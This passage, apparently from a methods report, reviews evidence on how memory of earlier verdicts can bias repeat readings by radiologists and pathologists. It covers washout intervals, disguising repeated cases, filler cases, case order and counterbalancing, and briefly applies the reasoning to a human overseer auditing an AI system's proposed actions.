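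The two studies therefore rule out a large effect. If radiologists had been 20 percentage points more consistent on the films they recognized, either study would almost certainly have detected it. But the results are compatible with a copying rate of 20 percent, which would reduce a shift of 10 percent to 8 percent.

Comparing recognized films with unrecognized ones also has a weakness that more data would not fix, because the two groups contain different films. Radiologists were better at telling old films from new when the films had several abnormalities. If having several abnormalities also makes it harder to see where a central line ends, readers will be less consistent on the films they are more likely to recognize, which could cancel out the effect of copying a remembered verdict. This might explain why the trend in the central-line study was the opposite of what was expected.

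Reading a case the same way twice can also cause a judge to recognize it. A radiologist who spots the same odd nodule both times may find the film familiar because of it. If she misses the nodule the second time, she loses the detail most likely to remind her of the film. Recognition and consistency would then be linked even if she never copied a verdict. The lack of a clear link is therefore somewhat stronger evidence against copying, since there was reason to expect one anyway.

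Haygood and Evans call the findings on consistency somewhat contradictory and say that "the jury is still out", but the contradiction may be only apparent. Kallergi compared a short interval with a long one, so her experiment could detect any effect of memory, including one that the readers did not notice. The other two studies compared films that readers said they recognized with films they said they did not. If memory influenced readers without their noticing, it might raise consistency equally for both groups of films, and the comparison would miss it. The experiments also used different material. A PET/CT examination has many images and requires a lot of interpretation, so its readers had more conclusions to carry over than readers who decided which of two veins a tube was in.

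An investigator choosing between these results should probably assume some copying at intervals of a few days. Kallergi's readers give reason to suspect it, and the two studies that found no clear link were too small to rule it out. Excluding only the repeats that a judge says she recognized would be a mistake. It would leave any unrecognized influence in the data and change the mix of cases, because the films judges remember differ from those they forget.

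### Evidence from repeated survey questions

Survey researchers have the same problem when they ask people a question twice to see how reliable the answers are. A respondent who remembers her first answer and wants to appear consistent may repeat it, which makes the question look more reliable than it is. Surveys have the advantage that researchers can ask respondents what they answered the first time, which separates remembering an answer from happening to give the same one twice.

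In a study published in 1990, van Meurs and Saris asked members of a Dutch opinion panel whether they remembered an answer they had given about nine minutes earlier. Between 71 and 85 percent said they did, and about 70 percent of those could reproduce it correctly. The other 30 percent misremembered, so a judge who consciously tries to repeat her old verdict may well give a different one.

Together, these figures imply that between 50 and 60 percent of respondents both claimed to remember their answer and got it right. That is an upper limit on how many remembered, because someone who has always disliked a political party can work out what she must have said about it nine minutes earlier without remembering her answer. In a survey with a four-month gap, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) tried to separate memory from other reasons for repeating an answer. They point out that a respondent's opinion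 may not have changed. Similarly, a radiologist may give the same verdict twice because the film shows the same thing.

None of this settles whether people who remember an answer tend to repeat it, since they may be able to reproduce it on request without letting it decide their next one. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (2020) notes that there is little evidence on how large memory effects are, even within a single survey. An expert's task also differs from a survey respondent's, because the expert can re-examine the film or document, while the respondent has only her own opinion to consult.

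Van Meurs and Saris found some patterns that probably apply to judges too. People found it harder to reproduce their answers as more time passed. They also did worse when questions on similar topics came in between, much as radiologists confuse one chest film with another. They did better when they had chosen an answer at the end of the scale. If judges likewise remember their most emphatic verdicts best, and those are the verdicts they are least likely to change, then copying would hide less drift than the simple formula suggests.

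## How long to wait before showing a case again

Waiting is the simplest way to keep a first verdict from influencing a second, but researchers wait for very different lengths of time. Haygood and colleagues found little published advice on the right interval. In their 2013 paper, they noted that one team had readers look for lung nodules again after two days, while another waited two years before a second search for rib fractures.

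### The forgetting curve

A forgetting curve shows how much a person remembers over time after learning something, and it usually falls steeply before flattening. According to Haygood and Evans, most forgetting happens within a month. Haygood and colleagues' 2018 survey of the field cites studies of non-medical images in which recognition dropped sharply over the first month. However, if people still remember an image after a month, they might still recognize it after a year.

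The table shows a curve of this shape, using invented figures. They are calculated by assuming that a judge recognizes 50 percent of the cases after one day and that this share then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days.

| Time since the first verdict | Cases still recognized |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% |
| 1 week | 19% |
| 2 weeks | 13% |
| 4 weeks | 9% |
| 7 weeks | 7% |
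| 9 months | 3% |
| 2 years | 2% |

On this curve, waiting two weeks instead of one day reduces recognition by 37 percentage points, while waiting nine months instead of seven weeks reduces it by only 4.

The curve probably flattens partly because some cases are much easier to forget than others. Haygood forgot some normal chest films within seconds of reporting on them, but remembered an unusual forearm after four years. Haygood and Evans remark that an investigator would need no gap if all cases were like those chest films, and that no gap would be long enough if all were like the forearm. The cases a judge still remembers after a month are mostly like the forearm. Leaving out the most striking cases may therefore help more than waiting another few months.

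The number of days is also only a rough guide to how much a judge will forget. One of the main reasons memories fade is that newer ones interfere with them. A radiologist who reads 140 chest films a week will see 280 others during a two-week gap, while someone who reads films only for the study may see none. The radiologist will probably forget more.

### How long researchers wait in practice

In their 2018 survey, Haygood and colleagues examined 110 experiments published in two radiology journals between 1973 and 2016. In 68 of them, memory could have biased the results, usually because readers saw the same or similar images on separate occasions. The reports of 16 of these did not indicate whether there was a gap between viewings, and another six experiments had no gap. In the other 46, the gap ranged from one day to two years, with a median of 14 days. The most common gap was one week.

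The average gap was about 25 days, excluding one experiment that waited two years. Including that experiment raises the average to 40.5 days. Of the 52 experiments whose gap is known, including those with no gap, 24 waited less than two weeks and only seven waited seven weeks or more.

Some readers waited longer than these figures suggest, because the survey used the lower end of any range a report gave. In *Observer Performance in the Use of Digital and Optical Microscopy*, for example, eight pathologists and trainees read tissue samples in four sessions at least two weeks apart. The average gap was about six weeks, and the whole study took about a year.

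Several other studies have used six weeks or more. In the British study behind *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?*, sixteen pathologists read every case in their specialty twice, six weeks apart, once under a microscope and once on a screen. A breast pathologist read 608 cases each time, which must have made any one of them harder to remember. *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy*, a study of doctors who examine the cervix for early signs of cancer, also used six weeks. The researchers chose this interval to reduce recall, and noted that several studies of digital slides had used at least three weeks.

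Using old cases from the judge's own practice allows a much longer gap without delaying the study. *Validation of diagnostic accuracy using digital slides in routine histopathology* used 306 archived cases from the researchers' institute, dating from 1998 to 2007, partly so that the pathologists would have had time to forget them. The original diagnosis can then serve as the first verdict. But the pathologist made that diagnosis during ordinary work, perhaps after talking to colleagues or ordering further tests, so the two readings may have taken place under different conditions.

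Researchers sometimes choose an interval without strong evidence for it. Joyce, Kassar and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing light to the reading room*, asked four radiologists to look for bleeding in 42 head scans, first in a bright room and then, more than six months later, in a dim one. They justified the wait by citing the experiment by Ryan and colleagues in which radiologists recognized some X-rays after one to three days. That experiment supports waiting longer than three days, but it does not show whether six months is better than six weeks.

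### The two-week rule in pathology

Since 2013, the College of American Pathologists has recommended waiting at least two weeks before showing a pathologist the same case again. The recommendation is for laboratories that want to replace the microscope with whole slide imaging, in which pathologists read scanned slides on a screen. Before using the system on patients, a laboratory should have pathologists diagnose at least 60 cases with both the microscope and the screen. If a pathologist's two diagnoses agree in less than 95 percent of cases, the laboratory should look for the cause.

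The washout period is meant to prevent pathologists from repeating their earlier diagnoses from memory. Suppose a pathologist finds a small tumor on the glass slide, but the scanned image is too blurred to show it. If she remembers the tumor, she may report it anyway, and the laboratory will not discover that the image was inadequate.

A panel reviewed the newer evidence and kept the two-week minimum because longer gaps made little difference to agreement. *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022) makes this a strong recommendation based on evidence of moderate quality. (The lead author is Andrew Evans, not the Karla Evans who tested radiologists' memory for X-rays.) The panel found 14 relevant studies. Pathologists gave the same diagnosis on glass and on screen in an average of 93.2 percent of cases when the two viewings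 were two to eight weeks apart, and 93.3 percent when they were more than eight weeks apart.

These figures only weakly support waiting two weeks specifically. The panel had no average for gaps shorter than two weeks, so its comparison cannot show whether two weeks is better than one week or no gap. The panel also acknowledged that nobody had designed a study to find the best interval for this purpose.

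The comparison would also have missed a fair amount of copying. Suppose pathologists would agree with themselves on 93 percent of cases if they remembered none of them, and that after a short gap they copied their first diagnosis on a fifth of the cases. By the formula in the previous section, their agreement would rise only to 94.4 percent. Agreement varied far more than that across the 33 studies that the panel used to set its 95 percent mark, where the middle half of the results ranged from 91.0 to 97.1 percent. Such differences could easily hide a rise of 1.4 points, especially with only 14 studies to compare.

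Intervals are hard to compare across studies because the cases also differ in difficulty. *A Randomized Study Comparing Digital Imaging to Traditional Glass Slide Microscopy* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2017) had 172 pathologists read the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart, in a different order and without telling them that the cases were the same. Pathologists who used glass slides both times agreed with themselves on only 79 percent of cases. That figure can't be attributed simply to forgetting over nine months, because the researchers had deliberately included many biopsies with abnormal but noninvasive growth, which are particularly hard to classify and would have lowered agreement after any interval.

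The most direct evidence in the panel's report is an experiment by Campbell and colleagues, in which three pathologists each read 60 glass slides and later read a second set containing both old and new ones. They correctly recalled 40 percent of the cases after two weeks and 31 percent after four. *Validation of digital microscopy* (Bertram, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2021) reports that Campbell and colleagues concluded this much recall was enough to cause significant bias.

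Neither review reports how often the three pathologists also claimed to recognize new slides. Without that figure, the 40 percent could reflect anything from a good memory to none. Peng's doctors claimed to recognize new films almost as often as old ones. If about half the slides in each second set were old, each percentage would be based on roughly 90 answers, and the fall from 40 to 31 percent could well be due to chance.

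Ninety percent of the 111 people who commented on the two-week rule in the panel's draft agreed with it, at least in part. Others wanted a four-week minimum or no washout. Some said a two-week wait would discourage laboratories from following the guideline. Those who wanted no washout argued that a pathologist who compares the slide and the image directly is more likely to notice that the scanner has missed a piece of tissue. The panel replied that a technician can check for this separately. It left laboratories free to choose another interval.

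Two weeks is therefore best understood as a practical compromise. Forgetting is fastest during this period, and the laboratory does not have to wait months, but there is no evidence that memory stops affecting judgments after two weeks.

### Studies of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives advice on studies in which doctors read medical images with and without new software that marks possible abnormalities. It recommends a well-controlled design that limits bias, and advises manufacturers to ask the agency to review their plans before the study begins. A manufacturer that is unsure how long readers should wait before seeing a case again can raise the question then. These recommendations are not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

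Some of these studies need no washout period. If radiologists will use a program as a second check, an investigator can ask them to read a scan, record a verdict, then immediately look at the program's marks and revise the verdict if they wish. They are supposed to remember the scan, as they would in practice. Haygood and colleagues found this type of design, in which readers see an image alone and then with additional information, in 22 of their 110 experiments.

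### Pathologists retested after nine months or more

Elmore later worked with the psychologist Tad Brunyé and others to test whether nine months was long enough. In *Do Physicians Remember Cases?*, Brunyé, Konold and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of memory in 48 resident pathologists (doctors still training in the specialty). The residents first diagnosed a set of digital breast biopsy slides. Between 9 and 39 months later, each read ten slides, five repeats and five new ones.

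A resident who had some memory of a slide might read it faster, feel more confident about the diagnosis or find the case less difficult, so the researchers compared repeated and new slides on all three measures. Slides that were repeats for some residents were new for others. Otherwise, the repeats might have seemed easier only because they were easier slides. The comparison also accounts for the residents' training, since anything they had learned in the meantime should have helped them with both old and new slides.

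Brunyé and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in reading time, confidence or difficulty, even among residents who had waited only 9 to 14 months. The researchers concluded that a gap of at least nine months prevents any detectable effect of the first reading.

A small effect would have been hard to detect, because the 48 residents provided only 240 readings of repeats and 240 of new slides. If reading times had a standard deviation of half the average, after allowing for differences between residents and between slides, the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percent in average reading time. If the residents had recognized one repeat in ten and read those slides in half the usual time, the average for repeats would have fallen by only 5 percent, and the study would have had about a one in five chance of detecting that.

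Memory can also affect cases in opposite ways. A resident who remembers a slide may finish it quickly, or she may keep searching for something she remembers finding, as Haygood did with the third nodule. Familiarity may make one resident more confident, while another remembers struggling with the case. These effects could partly cancel out in the averages.

The three measures also leave out the diagnosis itself. A resident could spend as long on a repeat as on a new slide and feel no more confident about it, but still lean toward her earlier diagnosis, which is the effect that matters most in a study of consistency.

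The experiment also had no group that waited only a few days or weeks. If residents had read slides faster after two weeks but not after nine months, the researchers would have had good evidence that their measures could detect memory and that the memory had faded. Without that comparison, they cannot rule out that reading time and confidence are poor indicators of memory at any interval. The result also does not show that an investigator has to wait nine months, because the effect could have disappeared after one month.

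### Choosing an interval

Charles Metz advised investigators in 1989 to leave as much time as possible between readings. Haygood and colleagues wrote in 2018 that seven weeks "should be adequate", which fits the finding that radiologists could no longer tell old skeletal films from new ones after about 50 days. The team also thought that even without a gap, conscious memory should play only a minor role if investigators take other precautions, such as changing the order of the images. But scans that Kallergi's two readers said they did not remember may still have influenced them.

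The table sets out the main evidence for each interval.

| Interval | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Kallergi's readers gave results similar to their first ones, then different results a month later | Only two readers, and practice could explain the change |
| 2 weeks | Minimum set by the College of American Pathologists; Campbell's pathologists recalled 40% of cases | No comparison with shorter gaps; no false-alarm rate |
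| 4 weeks | Most forgetting happens in the first month; Campbell's pathologists recalled 31% of cases | Forgetting studies used non-medical material; Campbell tested only three pathologists |
| 7 weeks | Radiologists' recognition of skeletal films fell to the level of guessing | Eleven radiologists, who had seen each film for three seconds |
| 9 months or more | Brunyé and colleagues found no difference in time, confidence or difficulty | Indirect measures, and no group with a short gap |
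| 2 to 3 years | Hardesty's radiologists recognized one mammogram in 28 chances | Only four radiologists |

For single images of a kind experts read every day, a gap of four to seven weeks seems a reasonable default. Two days is probably too short, and waiting much longer than seven weeks is hard to justify without another reason. Cases that a judge has studied at length or explained in writing may need a longer gap.

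### What a longer wait costs

Longer gaps make a study slower, particularly if judges see each case more than twice. Bertram and colleagues describe studies in which pathologists read every case up to four times, twice under a microscope and twice on a screen. Four readings require three gaps, which add up to six weeks with a two-week washout and more than two years with a nine-month washout.

Participants may also drop out between rounds. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, 208 pathologists completed the first round and 172 the second. In the colposcopy study, 71 doctors enrolled and 38 completed both rounds, although the gap was only six weeks. Some might have left even if the wait had been shorter. If careful or enthusiastic judges are more likely to return, those who remain may look more consistent than the original group would have.

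A less obvious drawback of a long wait is that the judge may change. Bertram and colleagues warn that a pathologist's diagnostic criteria may shift during a very long washout. She may also become more skilled, or her hospital may adopt new guidelines or buy better screens. The wait is meant to let her forget the cases, but these changes can also affect her second verdict.

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 of an AI system's proposed actions a second time. Whatever the interval, random inconsistency makes her change ten verdicts, five in each direction. She is also growing more lenient, which moves one more action from rejection to approval every month. After one month, she changes 11 verdicts, so her agreement with herself is 89 percent. After nine months, she changes 19 and her agreement is 81 percent. The one-month figure is a more accurate measure of how consistently she applies a fixed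 standard, because the longer wait makes her seem much more erratic when she has only become more lenient.

An auditor looking for drift would prefer the longer gap. After one month, the overseer's changes split six to five, which is too even to reveal her growing leniency. After nine months, they split 14 to 5, and the drift begins to show. A split this lopsided would still occur by chance about once in 16 trials, so the auditor would want more than 100 cases.

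Improvement in skill is harder to separate from random inconsistency. A trainee may miss some cancers and mistake some harmless growths for cancer. If she later corrects five errors of each kind, her verdicts will have changed ten times, five in each direction. An experienced pathologist who wavered on ten borderline cases could produce the same record. To tell the two apart, the investigator needs outside evidence, such as reliable diagnoses for the slides.

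Metz's advice to wait as long as possible makes more sense for the studies he had in mind, which compared imaging techniques. He also recommended that half the readers start with one technique and half with the other. If everyone improves during a long gap, each technique then benefits about equally from being second. The British pathology study similarly assigned the order of microscope and screen at random. Joyce and colleagues, however, had all four radiologists read in the bright room first. If the radiologists had improved over the following six months, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the dim room. The reported accuracy rates hardly differed, though, implying 164 correct readings out of 168 in the bright room and 166 in the dim one. Varying the order cannot help a study of one judge's consistency, because the change between the first and second readings is what the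 investigator is measuring.

One solution is to show the judge some repeats after about a month and others after nine months or more. The one-month repeats give an estimate of her ordinary inconsistency, and any additional disagreement after nine months suggests that something has changed. Forgetting will cause some of the increase, since she copies fewer old verdicts as her memory fades, but this effect should be small. On the invented forgetting curve, she recognizes 9 percent of cases after four weeks and 3 percent after nine months. If she copies her old verdict on a third of the cases she recognizes, and would otherwise change 15 percent of her verdicts, forgetting raises her disagreement by only about 0.3 percentage points. A rise of several points would therefore be hard to explain by forgetting alone, unless the first showing also influenced her verdicts on many cases she did not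 recognize.

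## Disguising repeats through appearance, filler cases and order

Waiting gives judges time to forget, but they remember some cases for years. Investigators can also make a repeat harder to recognize by removing details that might remind the judge of it, changing its appearance, mixing it with other cases and showing the cases in a new order.

### Removing cues

A patient's name is the most obvious sign that a case is a repeat. Investigators usually remove it anyway, along with the address and telephone number, to protect the patient's privacy. But Haygood and Evans point out that readers sometimes need to know the patient's age, sex and reason for the scan, and these can be memorable too. For example, most radiologists would remember a 94-year-old who had fallen off a horse.

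Dates and file numbers are seldom memorable, but they can reveal that a case is old. If every film in the June pile has a June date except one from January, the radiologist can guess that it is a repeat without remembering it. The investigator should give repeats dates and numbers that fit in with the surrounding cases.

Marks from the first reading are a bigger problem because they can reveal the verdict. Pathologists often put a dot of ink beside suspicious cells on a glass slide, and radiologists draw arrows or measure lumps on the screen. A pathologist who finds her own dot can infer her first verdict even if she doesn't remember the slide. Someone has to clean the slide or delete the on-screen marks before the same person reads the case again.

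An unusual finding is part of the film, so investigators can usually hide it only by leaving the film out. Haygood and Evans recommend excluding films with rare variations in anatomy or unrelated signs of serious disease, because an expert can name these findings and therefore remember them. This isn't always possible. In the central-line experiment by Ryan and colleagues, one patient had an unusual fold in the right lung with a vein along the bottom, and the line curled conspicuously into that vein. The researchers had few films of lines in this vein, so they used the film but showed it to each reader only once.

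### Altering the case itself

Investigators can also change how a case looks. Each method in the table hides something but may also affect the judge's conclusion.

| Alteration | What it hides | How it could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The overall layout | Anatomy with a natural top and bottom looks wrong |
| Mirroring | The layout and the side of a finding | Organs appear on the wrong side of the body |
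| Cropping | Distinctive details near the edges | The judge loses context or part of the abnormality |
| Rescanning | Color, brightness, dust and scratches | Fine detail becomes blurred or sharper |
| New labels | The old case number and patient details | A different age or history makes a disease seem more or less likely |

Whether an alteration is safe depends on the material. Tissue on a microscope slide usually has no natural top, so pathologists are used to seeing it at any angle, but a radiologist who receives an upside-down chest film will turn it the right way up. Mirroring a chest film puts the heart on the right, which is so rare in real patients that the radiologist would probably report it and remember the film. A mirrored knee looks like the other knee, as long as someone also changes the letter that marks the side.

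Cropping is reasonable if the verdict depends on a small area, as when a pathologist judges whether a particular cell is abnormal, but not if the pathologist has to see whether a tumor has grown into the surrounding tissue. New labels are harmless if they only replace one case number with another, but changing a patient's age from 70 to 30 could make a radiologist less likely to suspect cancer. Written cases need rewording instead, which can also change their meaning.

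Chin, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Inversion effects in the expert classification of mammograms and faces*, measured the effect of turning an image upside down. Eleven experienced radiologists and ten trainees saw 20 pairs of mammograms for one second each, both upright and inverted, and judged whether each pair was normal. The researchers scored how well participants told normal from abnormal using d′, where 0 is guessing. The experienced radiologists' score fell from 1.25 for upright mammograms to 0.99 for inverted ones, or from about 70 to 67 percent correct. The trainees did no worse with inverted mammograms.

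Chin and colleagues think that experienced radiologists learn to take in a mammogram as a whole, much as people take in a face, and that turning it upside down disrupts this. But radiologists can apparently cope with a lot of disruption. In an experiment by Harley and colleagues, which Chin and colleagues describe, experts had half a second to view chest films that had been cut into 25 squares and shuffled, and their score fell only from 1.23 to 1.09. Both experiments tested first impressions, and a radiologist with a minute to study an inverted mammogram might do just as well as with an upright one.

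### Testing whether an altered version is equivalent

Before using an altered version of a case, an investigator can check whether it leads judges to the same verdicts as the original. These judges should have seen neither version before, because remembering one could make the two appear more alike than they are. One group sees the original version of half the cases and the altered version of the other half, and a second group sees the reverse. Each judge sees each case only once, and any difference in strictness between judges affects both versions equally.

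The investigator can compare how often judges call each version of a case suspicious. An alteration might also make some cases look worse and others better, leaving the overall rate unchanged. To detect this, the investigator can check whether two judges who saw different versions of a case agree as often as two who saw the same version, as they should if the alteration makes no difference.

The investigator should decide in advance how large a shift would be tolerable and accept the altered version only if the results rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test would probably miss a real one. With 20 judges and 100 cases, there are 1,000 verdicts on each version. If two judges typically agree on 78 percent of cases, the estimated shift will have a margin of error of about three percentage points. A test of this size could usually rule out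 a shift of five points, but not a shift of two points.

The judges also need to be as experienced as those in the main study. If Chin and colleagues had tested only trainees, they might have concluded that turning a mammogram upside down does no harm.

*Quality Control Measures over 30 Years in a Multicenter Clinical Study* (Lorenzi, Braffett and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem in a study that has followed people with type 1 diabetes since the 1980s. Graders at the University of Wisconsin examine photographs of the patients' retinas for damage. When the study's clinics replaced film with digital cameras, brightness and color varied much more in the digital images than on film, so the grading center developed a standard way to correct them. It then compared film and digital images of the same eyes until graders agreed across the two formats as well as they had historically agreed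 when regrading film. This is a sensible standard for any disguise, since judges do not always give the same verdict twice even when a case is unaltered.

### The Aperio study

In *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*, Bauer, Hanna and colleagues (2024) combined several ways of disguising repeated cases when they tested the Aperio GT 450 DX, a scanner that turns glass slides into digital images. Leica Biosystems, which makes the scanner, paid for the study and employed seven of its fifteen authors.

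The researchers used 69 slides showing 23 features that pathologists need to recognize, such as fat cells, dead tissue and deposits of iron pigment. Each feature appeared in tissue from three sources. A technician scanned the slides and saved 202 small areas, or fields of view, each containing one to three of the features.

In the part of the study that measured consistency, three pathologists recorded the features they saw in all 202 fields in three sessions at least 14 days apart. Each field appeared in a different orientation every time, once in its original position and twice rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The pathologists did not know how many features a field contained. The researchers also added fields from 12 "wild card" slides as fillers and left them out of the analysis. A statistician who took no other part in the study randomized the rotations and the color of the annotations,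 so the pathologists could not rely on annotation color to recognize a field.

Bauer and colleagues compared each pathologist's answers across every pair of sessions. The answers matched in 2,129 of 2,277 comparisons, or 93.5 percent. The rates for the three pathologists were 96.0, 95.3 and 89.2 percent. Different pathologists agreed with each other 91.7 percent of the time.

The researchers report how often the answers matched, but not whether the pathologists recognized any of the fields, and they had no comparison group that saw the fields without rotation. The agreement figure therefore cannot show whether the disguise worked. If the pathologists had copied a remembered answer in a fifth of the comparisons, their true agreement would have been about 91.9 percent, almost the same as the agreement between different pathologists. A modest amount of copying could therefore explain why they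 appeared to agree with themselves more than with one another.

This hardly matters for a test of the scanner. Bauer and colleagues had decided in advance that the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval had to be at least 85 percent, and it was 92.4 percent. Memory would have had to determine about half the answers to turn a failure into that result. A study of how consistent the pathologists themselves are has much less room for error.

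In another part of the study, technicians scanned the slides on three different days, and a fourth pathologist read one set of scans in each session, again with the fields rotated. The pathologist's answers matched in 97.1 percent of comparisons, so the new scans, the rotation and the pathologist's own inconsistency together changed only about 3 percent of the answers. Unless memory of earlier answers hid some differences, rescanning on the same machine was a mild alteration for this task.

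### Filler cases and the share of repeats

The fillers in the Aperio study probably did little to hide the repeats. Only 12 of the 81 slides were fillers, so even if the researchers had used new ones each time, about 85 percent of the slides in the second session would have been repeats. A pathologist who suspected this could reasonably have assumed that any given slide was a repeat.

Fillers are most useful when they greatly outnumber the repeats, because a judge then has good reason to distrust a vague sense of familiarity. The table shows how often a film that seems familiar really is a repeat, based on the hit and false-alarm rates (57 and 36 percent) from the nodule experiment by Haygood and colleagues.

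| Share of repeats in the set | Chance that a familiar film is a repeat |
|---|---|
| 85% | 90% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 5% | 8% |

If only one film in twenty is a repeat, a radiologist who thinks she has seen a film before is wrong more than nine times out of ten, so she would do better to ignore the feeling and read the film afresh. Fillers don't help in this way if she vividly remembers the patient.

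Hiding 100 repeats at this rate requires 1,900 fillers. Few judges would read that many for a study, but a radiologist who reads 140 chest films a week at work reads that many in about three months. This is a strong reason to put repeats into a judge's ordinary work. In a separate experiment, an investigator may have to settle for something closer to the half-and-half mix that Brunyé and colleagues used.

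The fillers must also look like the repeats. Old cases may stand out because they come from a different scanner or use an outdated form. After the diabetes study switched to digital cameras, for example, an old photograph on film would have stood out among the new images.

Adding fillers makes the set larger, which should further weaken memory for any single case. Haygood and Evans advise investigators to use as many images as they can find and their readers have time for. Longer viewing makes an image more memorable, but they don't recommend a time limit for that reason alone. A hurried radiologist may read differently than she does at work.

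### The order of cases

Cases should appear in a new order every time, because recognizing one can remind a judge of the next. Haygood and Evans compare this to a spelling test. A child who can spell "that" when it follows "flat" may not be able to spell it elsewhere on the list, so teachers change the order. A radiologist who remembers that the film with the broken rib came just before the one with three nodules has a similar advantage if the films return in the same order.

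*Observer Performance in the Use of Digital and Optical Microscopy* took only some of these precautions. Its readers examined both whole slides and collections of 97 tiny tissue samples mounted together. The researchers randomized the order of the sessions for each reader and followed every session of whole slides with one of tiny samples, to make cases harder to recall. But the samples in each collection appeared in the same order under the microscope and on the screen, so one memorable sample could have helped a reader recognize its neighbors.

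A computer can produce a random order, though Haygood and Evans warn that some random-number generators give the same list every time. Some investigators have sorted cases by the patient's surname. This mixes the diseases well enough, since a patient's surname has nothing to do with whether she has a torn knee cartilage, but it always produces the same order, so it suits only cases that each judge sees once. The investigator should also avoid grouping all the abnormal cases, because the judge would soon notice.

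People tend to remember the first and last items in a series best. This suggests putting fillers at the beginning and end of the first session and the cases that will be repeated in the middle. Haygood and Evans say that the advantage for the first items is smaller when a large set is shown quickly.

### Counterbalancing

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether radiologists find more nodules in a bright room or a dim one. Each radiologist would find 80 of 100 nodules in either room, but on her second reading, memory helps her find four more. If everyone starts in the bright room, the average is 80 there and 84 in the dim room, which makes the dim room look better. If half the radiologists start in each room, both rooms average 82.

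This method, called counterbalancing, gives both rooms the same benefit from memory, though it does not stop anyone from remembering a film. Haygood and Evans describe an alternative in which the investigator mixes the two versions of each image in a single set, which should also balance the effects if the mixing is thorough.

Counterbalancing works less well when memory helps one condition more than the other. A radiologist who sees a sharp image first may remember a nodule that she would not have noticed in the blurred version. Seeing the blurred version first would help her much less with the sharp one. So even if half the radiologists start with each version, the blurred images will appear better than they are, and the investigator will underestimate the difference between the two.

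The method cannot remove the effect of memory from a measure of how one judge has changed, because her June verdict always comes after her January one, and memory can influence only the later verdict. Studying more radiologists doesn't solve the problem, because if copying earlier verdicts hides part of each one's shift, it hides part of the average shift too.

Haygood and Evans consider counterbalancing the most helpful precaution and think it can make a time gap unnecessary. That advice makes sense for comparing two rooms or two types of image. An investigator who wants to measure how a judge changes over time still needs the gap, the fillers and the other disguises.

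Counterbalancing can, however, prevent an altered appearance from being mistaken for drift. Suppose rotating films leads a radiologist to call four more per hundred suspicious. If she sees every film upright in January and rotated in June, she will seem to have become stricter. If half the films are instead rotated in January and upright in June, her suspicious verdicts will rise by four per hundred in one half and fall by four per hundred in the other, leaving no overall shift. The extra changes will still make her look less consistent, so the investigator needs to test the altered version first.

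### How inserted cases and long sessions affect reading

Inserting repeats can change how a judge reads, especially if abnormal cases are usually rare. In Norway's breast screening program, about 0.56 percent of examinations lead to a diagnosis of cancer, according to Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*. At that rate, screening would detect five or six cancers in a thousand examinations. Adding 20 repeats to that thousand, half of them showing cancer, would nearly triple the proportion of cancers.

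Including many abnormal repeats might make the radiologist more alert than usual. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a paper on missed breast cancers, explains that people searching images for something miss it more often when it is rare. An investigator can keep the mix realistic by choosing mostly normal repeats, but these provide little information about how consistently a radiologist detects cancer. Alternatively, the investigator can insert a few abnormal repeats at a time over a long period.

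Easy cancers might also affect how radiologists read later cases. In *Assessing the effect of a true-positive recall case in screening mammography*, Lewis and colleagues (2014) tested whether easy cancers help radiologists spot subtle ones. Eight radiologists read two sets of 40 cases. One set had four cancers, and the other had six, including two easy ones placed three and five cases before a subtle one.

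They found no evidence that this happened. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the radiologists averaged 0.884 without the easy cancers and 0.845 with them, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. Such a difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.49). In a second experiment, 16 radiologists read a set in which the easy cancers came immediately before the subtle ones, and their performance did not differ significantly between the two halves.

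Lewis and colleagues warned that inserting extra cancers as an audit might make experienced radiologists perform worse. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop in performance was not significant and the readings were so close together that the researchers could not rule out an effect of memory.

There is better evidence for the drift within long sessions mentioned earlier. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed six studies, two of which they combined. The table shows their estimates of the change between the beginning and end of a session. Changes in brackets were not statistically significant.

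| Session | Time per case | Abnormal cases detected | Normal cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | −16% | +15 points | +8 points |
| 50 mammograms | −23% | (−7 points) | (+7 points) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −18% | (−1 point) | +27 points |
| 100 chest X-rays | not recorded | −8 points | (+5 points) |
| 100 chest CT scans | −9% | −41 points | (+3 points) |

Readers sped up in every study that recorded time, but their accuracy changed in different ways. Accuracy fell most in the CT study, where each case had 20 images that scrolled past at a fixed speed. None of the studies was designed to measure changes during a session, and most used only a few case orders. Some of the apparent changes may therefore be due to later cases being harder or easier than earlier ones.

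In everyday screening, the effect seems to be much smaller. Backmann and colleagues analyzed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. They estimated that when a case was tenth in a batch, a radiologist detected 88.6 percent of the cancers that either of the two readers found, compared with 85.9 percent when it was 150th. The share of examinations that radiologists marked as suspicious also fell, from about 5.8 to 4.7 percent.

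That is about a fifth fewer suspicious verdicts, with no change in the radiologists' long-term standards. Shuffling the cases again for each session spreads the repeats throughout that session, so position should affect them about equally on both occasions if the sessions are the same length.

The opening cases may need separate treatment. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) report that seven English screening readers recalled women for further tests at a 2.3 percent higher rate in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Starting each session with ten fillers would avoid this difference and keep the repeats out of the most memorable positions.

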